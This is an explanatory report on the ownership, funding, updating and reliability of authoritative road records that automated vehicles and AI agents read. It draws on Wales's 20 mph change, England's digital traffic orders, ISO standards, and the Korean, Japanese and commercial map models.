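# Who should own and maintain the authoritative records that autonomous systems consult

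## What an authoritative record is and how machines use one

An authoritative record is a collection of data that a recognised organisation vouches for and that others may, or must, rely on for a stated purpose. Examples include nautical charts, land registers, national address files and government maps of speed limits. Until recently, nearly everyone who consulted them was a person, such as a ship's officer, a solicitor or a driver. Automated vehicles, drones, ships and AI agents now read the same records and act on them, sometimes within a second and without a person checking the entry first. It therefore matters more than before who keeps these records, who pays for them and who is responsible for the damage when an entry is wrong.

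Most of the records that matter to vehicles concern places, and most countries already have some arrangements for keeping them. Specialists call these arrangements a spatial data infrastructure, meaning the laws, agencies, standards and online services through which a country or region shares location data. A mapping agency, a land registry, a statistics office and a few hundred local councils might all belong to one. The United Nations committee of experts on the subject, UN-GGIM (global geospatial information management), publishes guidance for governments and has agreed on fourteen data themes, including transport, that it encourages every country to maintain.

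High-definition (HD) maps are newer, and companies own many of them. They show roads lane by lane, with the exact positions of kerbs, lane markings and signs. Automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control, use these maps. A system can compare the map with its sensor readings to locate the vehicle, and can look up what lies beyond the next bend. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that looks up information and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. An agent planning a day's deliveries might look up addresses, road closures and speed limits, and then book the vans.

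### One speed limit, from the minister to the dashboard

On 13 July 2022 Julie James, then the Welsh climate change minister, signed the *Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order 2022*. A 1984 Act sets the general limit on "restricted roads" at 30 miles per hour, and the order lowered it to 20 in Wales from 17 September 2023. The order contains no list of roads. A restricted road is, roughly, one with lamp-posts no more than 200 yards apart, according to the BBC's *20mph* explainer, published in the week of the change. To know the limit on a given street, somebody has to combine the general rule, the spacing of the lamp-posts and any local exception. The order sets the limit, so it cannot be wrong about it, but errors can enter at any later step.

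The exceptions came from the highway authorities, the public bodies in charge of the roads, which kept about 3 per cent of the 30 mph roads at the old limit. The Welsh Government collected their decisions on DataMapWales, its public map portal, and so acted as custodian, the organisation responsible for keeping the national record correct and available. It could publish only what the authorities sent, so mapmakers who wanted to prepare early had no complete record to copy. Less than three months before the default limit changed, Clark (2023) reported in *Councils not ready with 20mph maps as change to default limit nears* that many authorities had still not placed their maps on the portal and that some had yet to begin public consultation.

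The data that did arrive was uneven. DataMapWales' *Exceptions to 20mph default speed limits* shows the roads that stay at 30 mph, but only some authorities also marked the roads that had a 30 mph limit set by a specific order, so an unmarked street may mean different things in different counties. DataMapWales' *30mph roads in Wales* comes with a warning of "inaccuracies within the data" and has a buffer round each route, which turns the 30 mph line into a strip. A resident looking at the map can allow for that, but a program that only tests whether a vehicle's position falls inside a strip could also treat the mouth of a 20 mph side street as 30 mph.

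Republishers are firms and volunteer projects that take the custodian's data and pass it on in their own products. According to UN-GGIM's handbook for governments, *Strategic Pathway 4* (2025), data that one agency hands over to another immediately becomes stand-alone. The copy then goes stale if nobody updates it, or diverges from the original if somebody does.

In 2021, a local user of HERE, a company whose maps many car makers build into their cars, complained that it had changed the speed limit on the wrong roads in Llanelli, a town in south-west Wales that was among the first areas to try the lower limit (Archer (2021), in *Incorrect speed limit changes in Llanelli*). HERE's moderator replied that the company had received two traffic orders from the council and that its data might be a little ahead of the signs. Archer answered that the signs were already up, and that HERE's map had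 not changed in the trial area but had changed in large areas south of it. He got no reply. HERE may have misread the orders, or the orders may have covered more ground than the council's published map. Outsiders can't tell which, but a car using HERE's map would have had the wrong limit in either case.

Delivery to the vehicle is the next weak point. Garmin told the BBC that it worked with "external data vendors" and updated the street maps in its car devices up to twice a year, so even a perfect record in Cardiff could take months to reach a car. Twenty months after the change, Nation.Cymru's *Drivers ‘risk fines’ as old sat navs miss Wales’ 20mph zones* (2025) reported that many factory-fitted systems ran from SD cards or unpatched software and still lacked the new limits. The article links this to a rise in speeding offences in north Wales, from 62,742 in 2023 to 97,088 in 2024, according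 to the price-comparison firm MoneySuperMarket. The rise is weak evidence about sat-navs, because the lower limit applied for only the last three and a half months of 2023 but for all of 2024, and offences would probably have risen even if every map in Wales had been right.

At the end of the path something acts on the entry. In an OpenStreetMap forum thread, *Updating Wales Speed Limit changes for maxspeed*, the operator of a speeding-detection system explained that it took its limits from OpenStreetMap, the free world map that volunteers edit. One customer in Wales had noticed old limits. Quarella Road in Bridgend, for instance, was 20 on DataMapWales and 30 in OpenStreetMap, so the system would have passed a driver doing 28. Another forum member replied that a volunteer had converted a great many roads at the time of the change, and that the remedy for the rest was to go and survey them,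 since the government map was Crown copyright and off limits. (The Welsh Government has since put at least one layer derived from it, the 30 mph roads, under an open licence, so the position may be looser than that.)

When Wales lowered its default speed limit from 30 mph to 20 mph on 17 September 2023, an unsigned street with street lamps looked the same as it had the day before. The BBC noted that roads with the default limit no longer need 20 mph signs except where the limit changes. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, sensibly told drivers to follow the signs until sat-navs had been updated, and a vehicle's camera can read signs too. But a vehicle in the middle of an unsigned street can't detect the limit with its sensors, so it needs a record of the rule or a memory of the last sign it passed.

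### Authoritative, official, owner, custodian

An official dataset is not necessarily authoritative, though people often use the two words interchangeably. UN-GGIM's handbook defines an official dataset as one that the government fully endorses for specific purposes. Authority depends more on whether others can and do rely on the data. UN-GGIM's 2023 paper on authoritative data describes a continuum of "Control versus Trust", on which each country's position depends on its circumstances. Towards the control end, the state appoints a single source and requires everyone to use it, while towards the trust end, users rely on a source because it has served them well. The Welsh portal of July 2023 was official, but it was half empty and no developer could sensibly have built on it. The speeding-detection operator trusted OpenStreetMap for years without any government endorsement, but it is hard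 to call OpenStreetMap authoritative when nobody vouches for its individual entries.

The paper recommends a "fit-for-purpose" test, on the ground that whether data are authoritative depends heavily on their intended use. The buffered Welsh map is fine for a resident who wants to know what will happen to the street outside, but it is a poor input for a device that controls a car's speed. If a designation leaves out the purpose, people are more likely to use the data for the wrong one.

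Authority also need not belong to the state alone. Governments usually hold the mandate, but UN-GGIM's handbook describes private firms merging separate departmental datasets into a usable one, agencies buying commercial data, and citizens or volunteers collecting data where little exists. Wales had most of these at once: a government portal supplied by councils, commercial mapmakers, and volunteers who corrected streets one by one.

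Labelling data authoritative has drawbacks as well. The 2023 paper discusses policy and legal difficulties that include shifting contexts, diversity, competition and branding, and each can count against the label. A road dataset labelled authoritative when planners used it may not deserve the label once cars steer by it, yet labels tend to stay on. A label can also favour one supplier over rivals whose data are as good or better, or work as a brand that people trust instead of checking the data. Branding looks like the most serious problem for machines, because software is likely to reduce the label to a yes-or-no flag and lose its caveats. Having no labels is hardly better, because each developer would then choose a source and two cars on one street might follow different speed limits. A label that states its purpose and date seems the least bad option. The paper left AI aside, but a UN-GGIM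 working group has since issued a statement on AI regulation in the geospatial sector, which a United Nations (2025) report describes.

Owner and custodian are also distinct roles. ISO/TC 211, the international standards committee for geographic information, lists twenty roles that a party can have towards a dataset in its *CI_RoleCode*. These include owner, custodian, funder, distributor and publisher, and one organisation can hold several of them. According to the full definition in an Australian government vocabulary, the custodian accepts accountability and responsibility for the resource and ensures its care and maintenance. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because the custodian has to fix the data even if another party owns it and has the right to sell, license or withdraw it.

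Other documents don't always use "owner" and "custodian" as the ISO standard does. The UK government's *Data ownership in government* proposes a model with an owner, a steward and a custodian. Its "data owner" is a person or post responsible for a domain of data, which is much closer to ISO's custodian than to anyone with property rights. Even UN-GGIM's handbook says at one point that the owner is "usually the custodian". Anyone drafting a law or contract for an authoritative record should define both terms in it.

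### Features, rules and conditions

An autonomous vehicle can draw on three kinds of record. A feature record holds what exists and where, such as the lamp-posts on Quarella Road. A rule record holds what the law permits there, such as a 20 mph speed limit. A condition record holds what is true at the moment, such as a road closure caused by a burst water main this morning. These records go out of date at very different speeds, and they differ in how easily a vehicle can check them on the spot. A camera can confirm a lamp-post and can usually see the cones around a burst main, but it can confirm a rule only where there is a sign.

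Authoritative records also differ in whether they create legal facts or only report them. An entry in a constitutive record creates the fact. Someone who buys registered land in England or Wales becomes its legal owner only when the Land Registry enters the transfer, whatever the parties have signed. A descriptive record reports a fact established elsewhere. If a technician accidentally deleted a line from DataMapWales, the speed limit on the road it represents would not change. The UK's new digital traffic orders are also descriptive. *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service*, the government's guidance, describes them as extracts of the legal order. The distinction determines what counts as an error. A descriptive entry is wrong if it doesn't match the fact it reports, but a mistaken entry in a constitutive record may have legal force until someone with the power to correct it does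 so.

### When the reader is a machine

In both Llanelli and Bridgend, a person who knew the streets found the discrepancy. Human readers often check records this way without thinking about it. A driver whose sat-nav shows 70 mph outside a primary school ignores the sat-nav. Software will accept the 70 unless its developers wrote a test for it. Such a test is easy to write, but it catches only absurd values. A recorded limit of 30 mph where the real limit is 20 looks normal, and every stale entry in Wales was of that kind.

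Machines also fail together. When a driver misses a sign, the next driver will probably see it, but vehicles that read the same wrong entry will all make the same mistake at the same spot. This is why Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, had to recall its whole fleet in 2024 to correct its software and maps after one car hit a utility pole. Comparing two brands of map may help less than expected, because both firms may buy from the same vendor. Corrections spread as widely as errors if they arrive, but the Welsh cars with SD cards show how often they don't.

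When an AI agent consults a record, the people affected may never see the entry it used. When the Welsh speed limit changed, the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, asked employers in social care and delivery to plan working days that staff could complete within the law. If an agent planned a care worker's rounds using the old limit, she would receive a timetable that she could keep only by speeding, and it would not show the speeds it assumed. She might blame traffic for weeks before anyone checked the limit in the map data.

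Whoever sets up a record for readers like these, or has to judge one, faces the following decisions, roughly in this order:

1. What the record covers, and whether the record or the world prevails when they disagree.
2. Who owns it, and who pays.
3. How to combine the records of many agencies and countries.
4. How to keep entries current and correct the wrong ones.
5. How to measure quality, and how far to let vehicles rely on the result.
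6. On what terms AI agents get access.
7. Who is liable when a wrong entry causes harm.
8. How to protect the record against attack, breakdown and the withdrawal of whoever supplies it.

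## Deciding what the record covers and whether it or the world prevails

A shared record is expensive to build and maintain, so its sponsor should first ask whether machines need it. Several developers of automated vehicles think their vehicles don't need one, at least for road layout. They argue that if a vehicle can see where the lanes go, a stored description of the lanes adds cost and another source of mistakes.

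### Driving without an HD map

A company whose self-driving cars use HD maps first sends survey cars through a city. These scan the shape of the streets with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and staff and software then mark the lanes, stop lines and traffic lights. On the road, a self-driving car matches its live scan to the stored one to find its position to within several centimetres.

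Developers whose vehicles drive without HD maps train a neural network on a great deal of recorded driving. The network takes in camera images, and some developers add radar or lidar. It either picks a path directly or builds its own picture of lanes and objects, many times a second, and plans from that. An ordinary navigation map supplies the route.

Proponents of driving without HD maps argue partly from cost. A firm that uses the maps has to survey each city before it opens there and again as the roads change, whereas a vehicle whose neural network has learned what roads generally look like can try driving in a town it has never visited. They also argue that no map is ever fully current, so a safe vehicle must cope with roads that differ from its map, and a vehicle that can do that doesn't need the map. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a vehicle can handle an occasional surprise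 by slowing down or by stopping to contact a remote operator, but it can't do that at every junction.

Supporters of maps value them mainly as a check on a vehicle's sensors and software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors and software misjudge the lanes at one junction in 10,000 and that the map is out of date at one in 1,000. If the two failures were unrelated, they would coincide at one junction in ten million. They would coincide more often in practice because roadworks make the map outdated and leave confusing paint on the road in the same week. How much safety a map adds depends on how often both fail together, and developers rarely publish that figure.

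In 2026, whether a company uses HD maps depends mostly on its type of business. Waymo runs a public driverless taxi service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities, and maps each city before it opens there. The Chinese company Baidu also built its Apollo Go taxi service on HD maps. Tesla sells driver assistance that uses no HD map. It began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and early in 2026 it started some rides without one. Wayve, a London company, also works without HD maps and is supplying its software to Nissan. In China, Xpeng, Li Auto and Huawei removed HD maps from their city driver assistance in 2023 and 2024, though the driver must still watch the road.

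This split is weak evidence about safety, because a taxi firm chooses its city and can afford to map it, while a car maker's customers drive wherever they like.

Developers of "mapless" vehicles reject centimetre-level records of road features, but some still use less detailed map data. At a public presentation in 2022, Tesla's engineers described feeding their network coarse map data, such as the number of lanes on a road, because it helped at junctions. None of these developers has shown that a vehicle can operate without records of rules.

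### What no sensor can supply

The new 20 mph limit on the unsigned Welsh street is the clearest example of a fact that no camera can detect. Another comes from the law on automated vehicles. Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which covers Great Britain, requires the minister who authorises a self-driving feature to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the legal test for driving itself. No roadside sign marks where those locations end, so even a car that needs no map to steer will need a record of where it may drive itself.

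Other facts are too far away or too far in the future for sensors to detect when a system needs them. Around 1,600 lorries and other vehicles hit bridges in Britain each year, according to Causeway, a firm that sells traffic-order software to councils. A lidar could measure the height of the arch, but by then the lorry may be in a lane where it can't turn round. Sensors can't detect at nine a closure that starts at ten, and an agent planning tomorrow's deliveries has no sensors on the street.

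A sponsor with limited money should start with rules and planned changes and add lane-level geometry later. Every developer needs the same rules, and none can observe all of them. Developers disagree about whether they need lane-level geometry, and those who need it already pay for their own. The record still needs some geometry, because a speed limit that starts 40 metres north of Mill Lane can't be applied without a road network that includes Mill Lane. A simple line for each road, with a stable identifier, is enough for most rules.

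### Records without legal force

Many of the rule records that machines read have no legal force, and their publishers say so. Britain's digital traffic orders are "not a legal document", according to *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service*, and Causeway explains that the signed or sealed order kept by each authority remains the definitive reference.

In the United States, lawyers and software both read federal regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. A notice at the top of eCFR's *§ 15.101 Applicability*, a page of aviation rules, states that the site is not an official legal edition because the official one is in print. The page's text as of 7 August 2026 included changes made a week earlier. The government reissues the printed volumes only once a year, so a program that relied only on the official edition would have to start from the latest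 printed volume and apply every later amendment itself. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, has a similar notice on its consolidated texts, which merge a law with its amendments. It states that these texts are for documentation only and have no legal effect.

Such notices are reasonable because whoever turns a legal text into data can make mistakes, and if both versions had legal force, a court would have to choose between them if they differed. The notices also protect the publisher from claims. But a developer cannot load a sealed paper order into a car, so in practice machines use the version with no legal force.

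Governments can make an electronic record authoritative. The electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal has been the authentic one since 2013. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a register of authorised vehicles, and an authorisation takes effect only on entry in it, which makes the register constitutive for authorisations. A suspension, however, takes effect when the minister issues the notice, or at a later time that the notice specifies, and the minister must then amend the register "as soon as possible". Until the minister does so, anyone checking the register will find a suspended vehicle listed as authorised. Because one register can be constitutive for some entries and descriptive for others, its software should label each entry accordingly.

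### England's digital traffic orders

Councils in Britain set speed limits, parking restrictions, one-way streets and road closures through traffic regulation orders, which are usually paper documents. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, the technical guide to the new data format, traces the reform to a study the department published in 2018. Orders were hard to obtain, had no standard machine-readable format and were not held centrally, so private firms had to collect the data by hand. Trials followed, one with eight local authorities and a later one using real orders from four.

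The Department for Transport's consultation response, *Traffic regulation orders*, describes a proposal for authorities in England to publish open data on all types of order, on a platform the department would build. HAUC(UK), which brings together highway authorities and utility companies, reports in its notice *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* (2025) that more than 87 per cent of respondents were in favour.

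Parliament then passed section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets the Secretary of State, or the Welsh Ministers for Wales, make regulations requiring authorities to provide information about their orders. The regulations must specify who receives the information, when, and in what form. Ministers may make them only if they think the information will help automated vehicles, or equipment that drives other vehicles or helps to drive them. Section 93 itself places no duty on councils and contains no penalty for an authority that sends nothing.

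The service covers permanent, experimental and temporary traffic orders, orders for London, closures for special events, and speed limits that an authority sets for particular roads. It leaves out the general limit on roads with street lamps, so it will have no record of the limit on a street that is 30 mph only because it has lamp-posts. A vehicle will still have to work out that limit, as in Wales.

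Old orders are a second gap. Causeway expects the regulations to cover only new and changed orders at first, with later regulations adding older ones, although section 93 would allow ministers to include them from the start. For some years, then, a road with no restriction in the data could be unrestricted, or it could have a restriction from 1998 that nobody has uploaded. Software has to treat its status as unknown, but a programmer used to complete databases could easily treat the road as unrestricted.

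Authorities can already send data voluntarily. The department ran a private trial of the central service from October 2024, and *Digital TRO project enters 'beta phase'* (Huseyin, 2025) reported that it opened to everyone a year later. Anyone can register and take the data for free, but the service has only an interface for other software, with no map or screen for the public. According to Causeway, by mid-2026 it held around 130,000 orders from 200 authorities and had more than 250 data consumers. Causeway also estimates that authorities make hundreds of thousands of orders a year, so the service holds fewer orders than they make in one year.

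The date on which sending becomes compulsory has slipped repeatedly. The department consulted on draft regulations from 23 January to 21 March 2025. In July 2025 a group of suppliers and road organisations complained in an open letter to the roads minister that the expected date had moved from July 2025 to October and was drifting into 2026 (reported in Moran, 2025, *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*).

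Most of the published dates come from firms that sell the software, and they need checking. AppyWay's *How to digitise your traffic orders before the Q1 FY26 deadline* told councils that they had to digitise new orders by the first quarter of the 2026 financial year. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, an entry in a tracker of technology law, dates the start of the power to 15 May 2026. Even if the regulations had taken effect that day, and councils had been given the three months or so that both vendors expect, the deadline would have fallen in August.

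At the end of September 2026, AppyWay wrote in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that it expected the regulations to go before Parliament "soon", with roughly 12 weeks to comply. Causeway had guessed autumn 2026 or spring 2027. The department's guide gives no date and describes the mandate only as "subject to necessary legislation coming into force". AppyWay also wrongly tells councils that the Act already makes digital data a legal requirement, when section 93 only permits such a requirement. The earliest compliance date, 12 weeks after AppyWay's update, would be 22 December 2026, so by the vendors' estimates councils are still sending data by choice in early December.

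Funding is further along. AppyWay reports that on 24 September the department confirmed £37,000 for each highway authority in England, about £5.9 million in total. That implies roughly 160 authorities, but Causeway counts 200 as already publishing, so the two firms must be counting different things.

### From the rule maker to the vehicle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series of standards, ISO 24315, called "management of electronic traffic regulations" (METR). It describes the whole process, and the English service covers the middle of it. ISO published the series' operational concept (ISO, 2025) and system requirements (ISO, 2025) in October 2025. In an invented example of how the steps fit together, a county council decides to lower the speed limit on an unlit road past a new housing estate from 50 mph to 30 mph, starting on 1 March.

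1. **Rule maker.** The council makes the order. Under the standard it is also responsible for maintaining its rules and for defining their location accurately.
2. **Translation.** The council or its supplier turns the order into a standard electronic rule. Somebody has to convert "from a point 40 metres north of Mill Lane" into a position on a road network, and a slip here puts the limit on the wrong stretch.
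3. **Signature.** The responsible organisation adds a digital signature. A valid signature shows who vouched for the rule and that nobody has altered it since. It is just as valid on a bad translation.
4. **Collection.** A collecting body gathers the rules for an area and a purpose, such as freight, kerbside parking or automated driving.
5. **Distribution.** Vehicles receive the rules they need. The council announced this limit weeks ahead, so a vehicle can download it before setting out. ISO calls that a pre-announced rule. A rule that arises while the last download still counts as fresh, such as a closure for a burst main, is "emergent", and the system has to push it to vehicles, often from a local transmitter.
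6. **Verification.** The vehicle checks that the rule is authentic and responds to it.
7. **Discrepancy report.** If the rule doesn't match the road, the vehicle can notify a discrepancy handler, who investigates and corrects the entry.

The draft vocabulary, ISO (2024), already had the same sequence, with translation and signature as one step. England's service collects and distributes the data. The councils or their suppliers do the translation, and vehicles or their suppliers fetch the data on their own schedule.

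ISO leaves the legal effect of electronic rules to national or local law, and notes that many places begin with records that are for information only. The standard therefore gives no guidance on which to obey when a vehicle receives a genuine, signed, up-to-date rule and then passes a sign that contradicts it.

### A sign showing 30 and a record of 50

Whether the record or the world should prevail depends on the kind of fact. For records of features and conditions, the world has to prevail, because a wall's location doesn't depend on the map. For an entry that creates the fact it records, such as the grant of a vehicle's authorisation, the record prevails by definition. Traffic rules are harder because the sign and the record are both copies of the traffic order, and either can be wrong.

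On the road past the housing estate, a vehicle's camera may read a 30 sign while its record gives a limit of 50. Most likely, the council has lowered the limit and the record is out of date. But a contractor may have left the 30 sign behind after roadworks, in which case 50 is correct. If the sign shows 50 and the record has 30, the council's order may have taken effect before a crew changed the signs, or somebody may have attached the 30 limit to the wrong road in the record. The table gives the speed a vehicle would adopt in each case under three precedence rules.

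| What happened | Limit in the order | Sign prevails | Record prevails | Lower value prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 30, record 50: record is stale | 30 | 30 | **50, too fast** | 30 |
| Sign 30, record 50: old roadworks sign | 50 | 30, too slow | 50 | 30, too slow |
| Sign 50, record 30: signs not yet changed | 30 | **50, too fast** | 30 | 30 |
| Sign 50, record 30: limit on wrong road | 50 | 50 | 30, too slow | 30, too slow |

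Driving too fast is a much worse error than driving too slowly. The *Highway Code*, Britain's official guide for road users, gives a stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 mph and 53 metres at 50. If a child steps out 23 metres ahead, a car doing 30 stops just in time. A car doing 50 covers 15 of those metres before the brakes take effect and, braking at the *Highway Code*'s rate, is still doing about 44 mph when it reaches the child. An automated vehicle may react sooner than a person, but it can't brake much harder.

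Driving too slowly also causes problems. At 30 mph instead of 50, each mile takes 48 seconds longer. If a thousand vehicles a day slow down for a mile because of one forgotten roadworks sign, they lose about 13 hours a day in total. Drivers behind approach them with a 20 mph difference in speed, and some will overtake badly. Passengers also lose patience. Causeway makes a similar point about the speed warnings in new cars, which drivers will switch off if the data behind them is unreliable.

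**The sign prevails.** This rule is the closest to how British law treats human drivers. Transport Scotland's *Consultation on Traffic Regulation Orders analysis report* notes that an authority must indicate an order on the road, and that on an unlit road a court can't convict a driver of speeding unless signs showed the limit. The rule also works for temporary limits that nobody has uploaded. However, it is only as reliable as the signs and cameras, which can fail because of dirt, overgrown hedges or a sign that belongs to a side road, and it can't be applied where there is no sign.

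**If the record prevails**, all vehicles behave alike, an inspector can check their conduct against one file, and one correction fixes the whole fleet. But a single outdated entry sends the whole fleet past the estate at 50 despite a 30 sign. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the minister suspend a vehicle's authorisation without the company's consent after one traffic infraction, though Part 1 was not yet in force in June 2026. No sensible developer would accept that risk with a record as incomplete as England's. It becomes reasonable only where the record is complete and the law protects those who follow it.

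**The lower value prevails.** The vehicle speeds only if the sign and the record both give too high a limit, so the last column of the table has no bold entries. It drives too slowly whenever either gives too low a limit, so anyone can slow traffic by putting up a fake 30 sign.

For speed limits, the lower value looks like the best default while records are incomplete, provided that the vehicle also reports the discrepancy. Without reports, nobody removes the forgotten roadworks sign, and the 13 hours recur every day. The same default works for height and weight limits, where the lower figure is also clearly safer. It fails for rules where neither option is safer. If the sign says a street is one-way northbound and the record says southbound, a vehicle can obey both only by not entering. A vehicle already in the street has to choose, and it should follow the sign because other drivers are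 following it.

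## Choosing an owner and a way to pay

The government owns England's central store of traffic orders, which is free to use. Companies own most of the other road data that cars use, and volunteers maintain much of the rest. About ten years ago, South Korea and Japan each set out to make a national road map for automated driving. Korea gave the job to its state mapping agency. In Japan, car makers and mapping firms founded a company to make the map, and a state-backed fund later invested in it.

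### Why maps are hard to pay for

Surveying a street costs the same whether one car uses the result or a million do. *The Economics of Maps* (Nagaraj and Stern, 2020) calls map data "non-rival" because one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. A mapmaker has to recover a large upfront cost from customers who each cost almost nothing to serve, so charging each customer only the cost of serving them would not pay for the survey.

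Where copying is easy, few firms have a reason to pay that bill. American copyright protects the way a mapmaker expresses a map but not the facts in it, so a rival can lawfully reuse the fact that Mill Lane is one-way. Copying is riskier in the EU and Britain, which also have a database right that protects the investment in compiling a database and lasts 15 years. Mapmakers defend themselves with contracts, secrecy and sometimes invented streets, which expose anyone who copies them. Invented streets do little harm on a paper map, but they cause problems for a delivery agent that plans a route along one.

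Where copying is hard, firms survey the same streets again. Nagaraj and Stern count four organisations (Google, Microsoft, TomTom and the OpenStreetCam project) that each set out to photograph and locate the entire American road network. If each survey cost 10 million (an invented figure), the country would spend 40 million on one set of facts. A second independent survey helps catch errors, since any disagreement shows that at least one survey is wrong, but it is hard to see what a fourth adds.

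Private owners also map first where the customers are. Commercial satellite firms hold far more images of cities than of the countryside, according to Nagaraj and Stern, and more of cities in rich countries than in poor ones. Suppose a map of a rural county costs 1 million a year and is worth 1.5 million to the farmers, parcel firms and ambulance crews who would use it. If the mapmaker can collect only 800,000 from them, it won't make the map, even though the map would be worth more than it cost.

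High fixed costs also keep the number of suppliers small. When Nagaraj and Stern wrote, TomTom and HERE controlled the market for worldwide street data, so a car maker unhappy with one of them had only one alternative.

### South Korea's state map

South Korea's National Geographic Information Institute first gave away its precise road map on 29 February 2016. Shin, writing in the trade press, says it did so because car makers, research institutes and start-ups all needed such a map but were short of the money and technology to make one.

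The map has a scale of 1:500 and shows 14 kinds of information, including lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, according to Yoo's *Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport to Prepare for Autonomous Driving Era*. By August 2021 the institute had mapped about 6,000 km of expressways and main urban roads and supplied more than 18,000 maps to over 1,200 institutions and companies. It planned to add about 14,000 km of national highways by the end of 2022. The 2022 budget included 16 billion won (about $14 million) for the highways in four regions. If that covered all 14,000 km, the cost would be about 1.1 million won (about $1,000) per kilometre, but it probably covered only part of them, so the real cost per kilometre is probably higher.

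The maps of expressways and national highways were complete in 2023, and since April of that year companies and the public have been able to use the data for free. The Asia Business Daily's *High-Precision Road Maps Required for Autonomous Driving Now Support General National Roads* gives 2027 as the target for urban and major roads. In 2021 the ministry hoped to finish mapping the larger local roads by 2025. The two plans don't cover quite the same roads, but the work seems to be running late.

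The state owns the map, but the institute contracts out the surveying. *이지스, 국내 정밀도로지도 솔루션 점유율 85% 돌파* (이 and 설, 2026) reports a claim by the software company Egis that its tools are used in more than 85 per cent of the country's main road-map projects. If the company's figure is roughly right, the state depends on one firm's software to make its map.

The government also requires other publishers of precise road maps to submit them for state review and pay a fee. A 2022 amendment was meant to simplify the procedure for new and revised editions, and a draft rule, *공간정보의 구축 및 관리 등에 관한 법률 시행규칙 일부개정령안*, followed it. Each review presumably delays private mapmakers' corrections.

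Keeping the map current is the harder part. Korea's Autonomous Vehicle Act, in the text published by the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (2024), has an article on building and updating precise road maps, which gives the work a firmer basis than an annual budget line. *정밀도로지도 공간관계 참조객체의 속성 입력 자동화에 관한 연구* (성, 민 and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute setting up a quick procedure for updating stretches that have changed. But expressway operators, provinces and cities are the ones who repaint junctions, and the mapping agency's surveyors may find out only on their next visit. A government that copies the Korean model should write into the law a duty for road authorities to report their works by a deadline.

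Politics may turn out to be the weak point. In its January 2026 plan for a self-driving test city in Gwangju, *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (국토교통부, 2026), the land ministry concludes that the world is moving towards Tesla's method of learning from recorded driving. It intends to divide 200 cars among about three firms and collect their driving data in a standard format that companies can share and trade. None of the plan's five groups of tasks includes the road map. This is weak evidence that the map is in trouble, because the institute is a separate body with its own contracts, and Egis was still advertising its share of them in September. But the ministry is now subsidising a second dataset that, like the map, is expensive to collect and cheap to copy, and the two may end up competing for money.

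### Japan's jointly founded company

Mitsubishi Electric, nine car makers, and several mapping and surveying firms, including Zenrin and Pasco, founded Japan's Dynamic Map Platform in 2016. A state-backed investment fund joined in 2017. The founders reasoned that no car maker would win customers by having a better survey of the Tomei Expressway than its rivals, so they could pay for one survey together and compete on what they built with it. The company licenses the result to car makers and mapping firms. This arrangement avoids duplicate surveys, and it worked for the roads that everybody wanted first. Within about three years, the company had mapped about 30,000 km of expressway, counting each direction separately.

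It has done less well at making money. In 2019 it bought Ushr, an American firm that maps highways for General Motors' driver assistance, and in March 2025 it listed on the Tokyo stock exchange while still making losses. The Japanese state continued to pay for some of the research. *車両プローブ情報等による高精度３次元地図更新に関する研究開発* (2021) describes a project in which NEDO, the state agency for industrial technology, hired the company to study how to update its map from data sent back by vehicles.

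Part of the trouble is that the customers the founders expected haven't arrived. A road ministry official writes in DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026) that automated driving is already a service in some American and Chinese cities but has not become a business in Japan. Until there are fleets to buy its lane-level maps, a shared company can't sell them, and its founders have little reason to cover its losses indefinitely. Start-ups may also find the arrangement unfair, because they have to license their maps from a company that their competitors set up.

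### Buying from HERE or TomTom

Most car makers buy their map data. The supplier surveys the world once and licenses the data to many customers, which avoids duplicating the work. The licence prices that have become public are much lower than the cost of surveying. Nagaraj and Stern report that Uber planned in 2016 to spend $500 million on mapping the world itself, yet its consumer app ran largely on Google Maps, for which it paid $58 million over three years. Tesla reportedly paid about $5 million for a two-year licence from Mapbox, a firm that builds maps partly on open data. Both deals were for ordinary navigation maps. Suppliers keep the price of lane-level data private, so a buyer can't easily tell whether it is paying more than a rival.

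The ownership of HERE, the mapping company, shows how much customers can worry about who controls a supplier. Audi, BMW and Daimler bought it from Nokia in 2015 for about €2.8 billion, partly to keep it from a technology firm. Other industrial investors have since taken shares.

In a submission to Australian regulators, HERE (2024) argued for "live" maps, which combine sensor data from the vehicles of many manufacturers and update in near-real time. It also wrote that it did not believe an automated vehicle could operate safely among ordinary traffic without a map. HERE sells maps, so it has a commercial interest in that view, just as Tesla and Wayve have an interest in the opposite one. HERE makes a much stronger case for maps as a source of unposted rules, such as school-zone limits that vary between Australian states. Some of its evidence is out of date. HERE said California would be the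 first American state to require speed warnings in new cars, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

This arrangement works least well for people who aren't customers. A car maker can write correction times into its contract, but Archer, who complained to HERE about the Llanelli limits, had no contract to rely on.

### Waymo's private map

Waymo makes maps for its own cars and does not sell them to competitors. Nagaraj and Stern note that high-definition maps for automated vehicles generally come with tight restrictions on copying, and a company that keeps its map in house needs no licence terms.

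Because Waymo controls the whole chain, from the records to the vehicles, it could correct all 672 vehicles in the 2024 recall without having to persuade a supplier that anything was wrong. A car maker that buys its records from a vendor, which buys them from a council, can't do that.

When Waymo keeps its map private, other companies and the public are worse off. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, has to map the same San Francisco streets for itself, as Cruise did until General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024. The city gets no copy of Waymo's map. If Waymo's cars detect a sign that contradicts the official speed limit, Waymo may correct its own map and leave the public one wrong. Nobody outside the company can check its map before an accident. This may be tolerable for kerbs and lane lines, which a car also detects, but for speed limits it would leave each company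 with its own version of the law.

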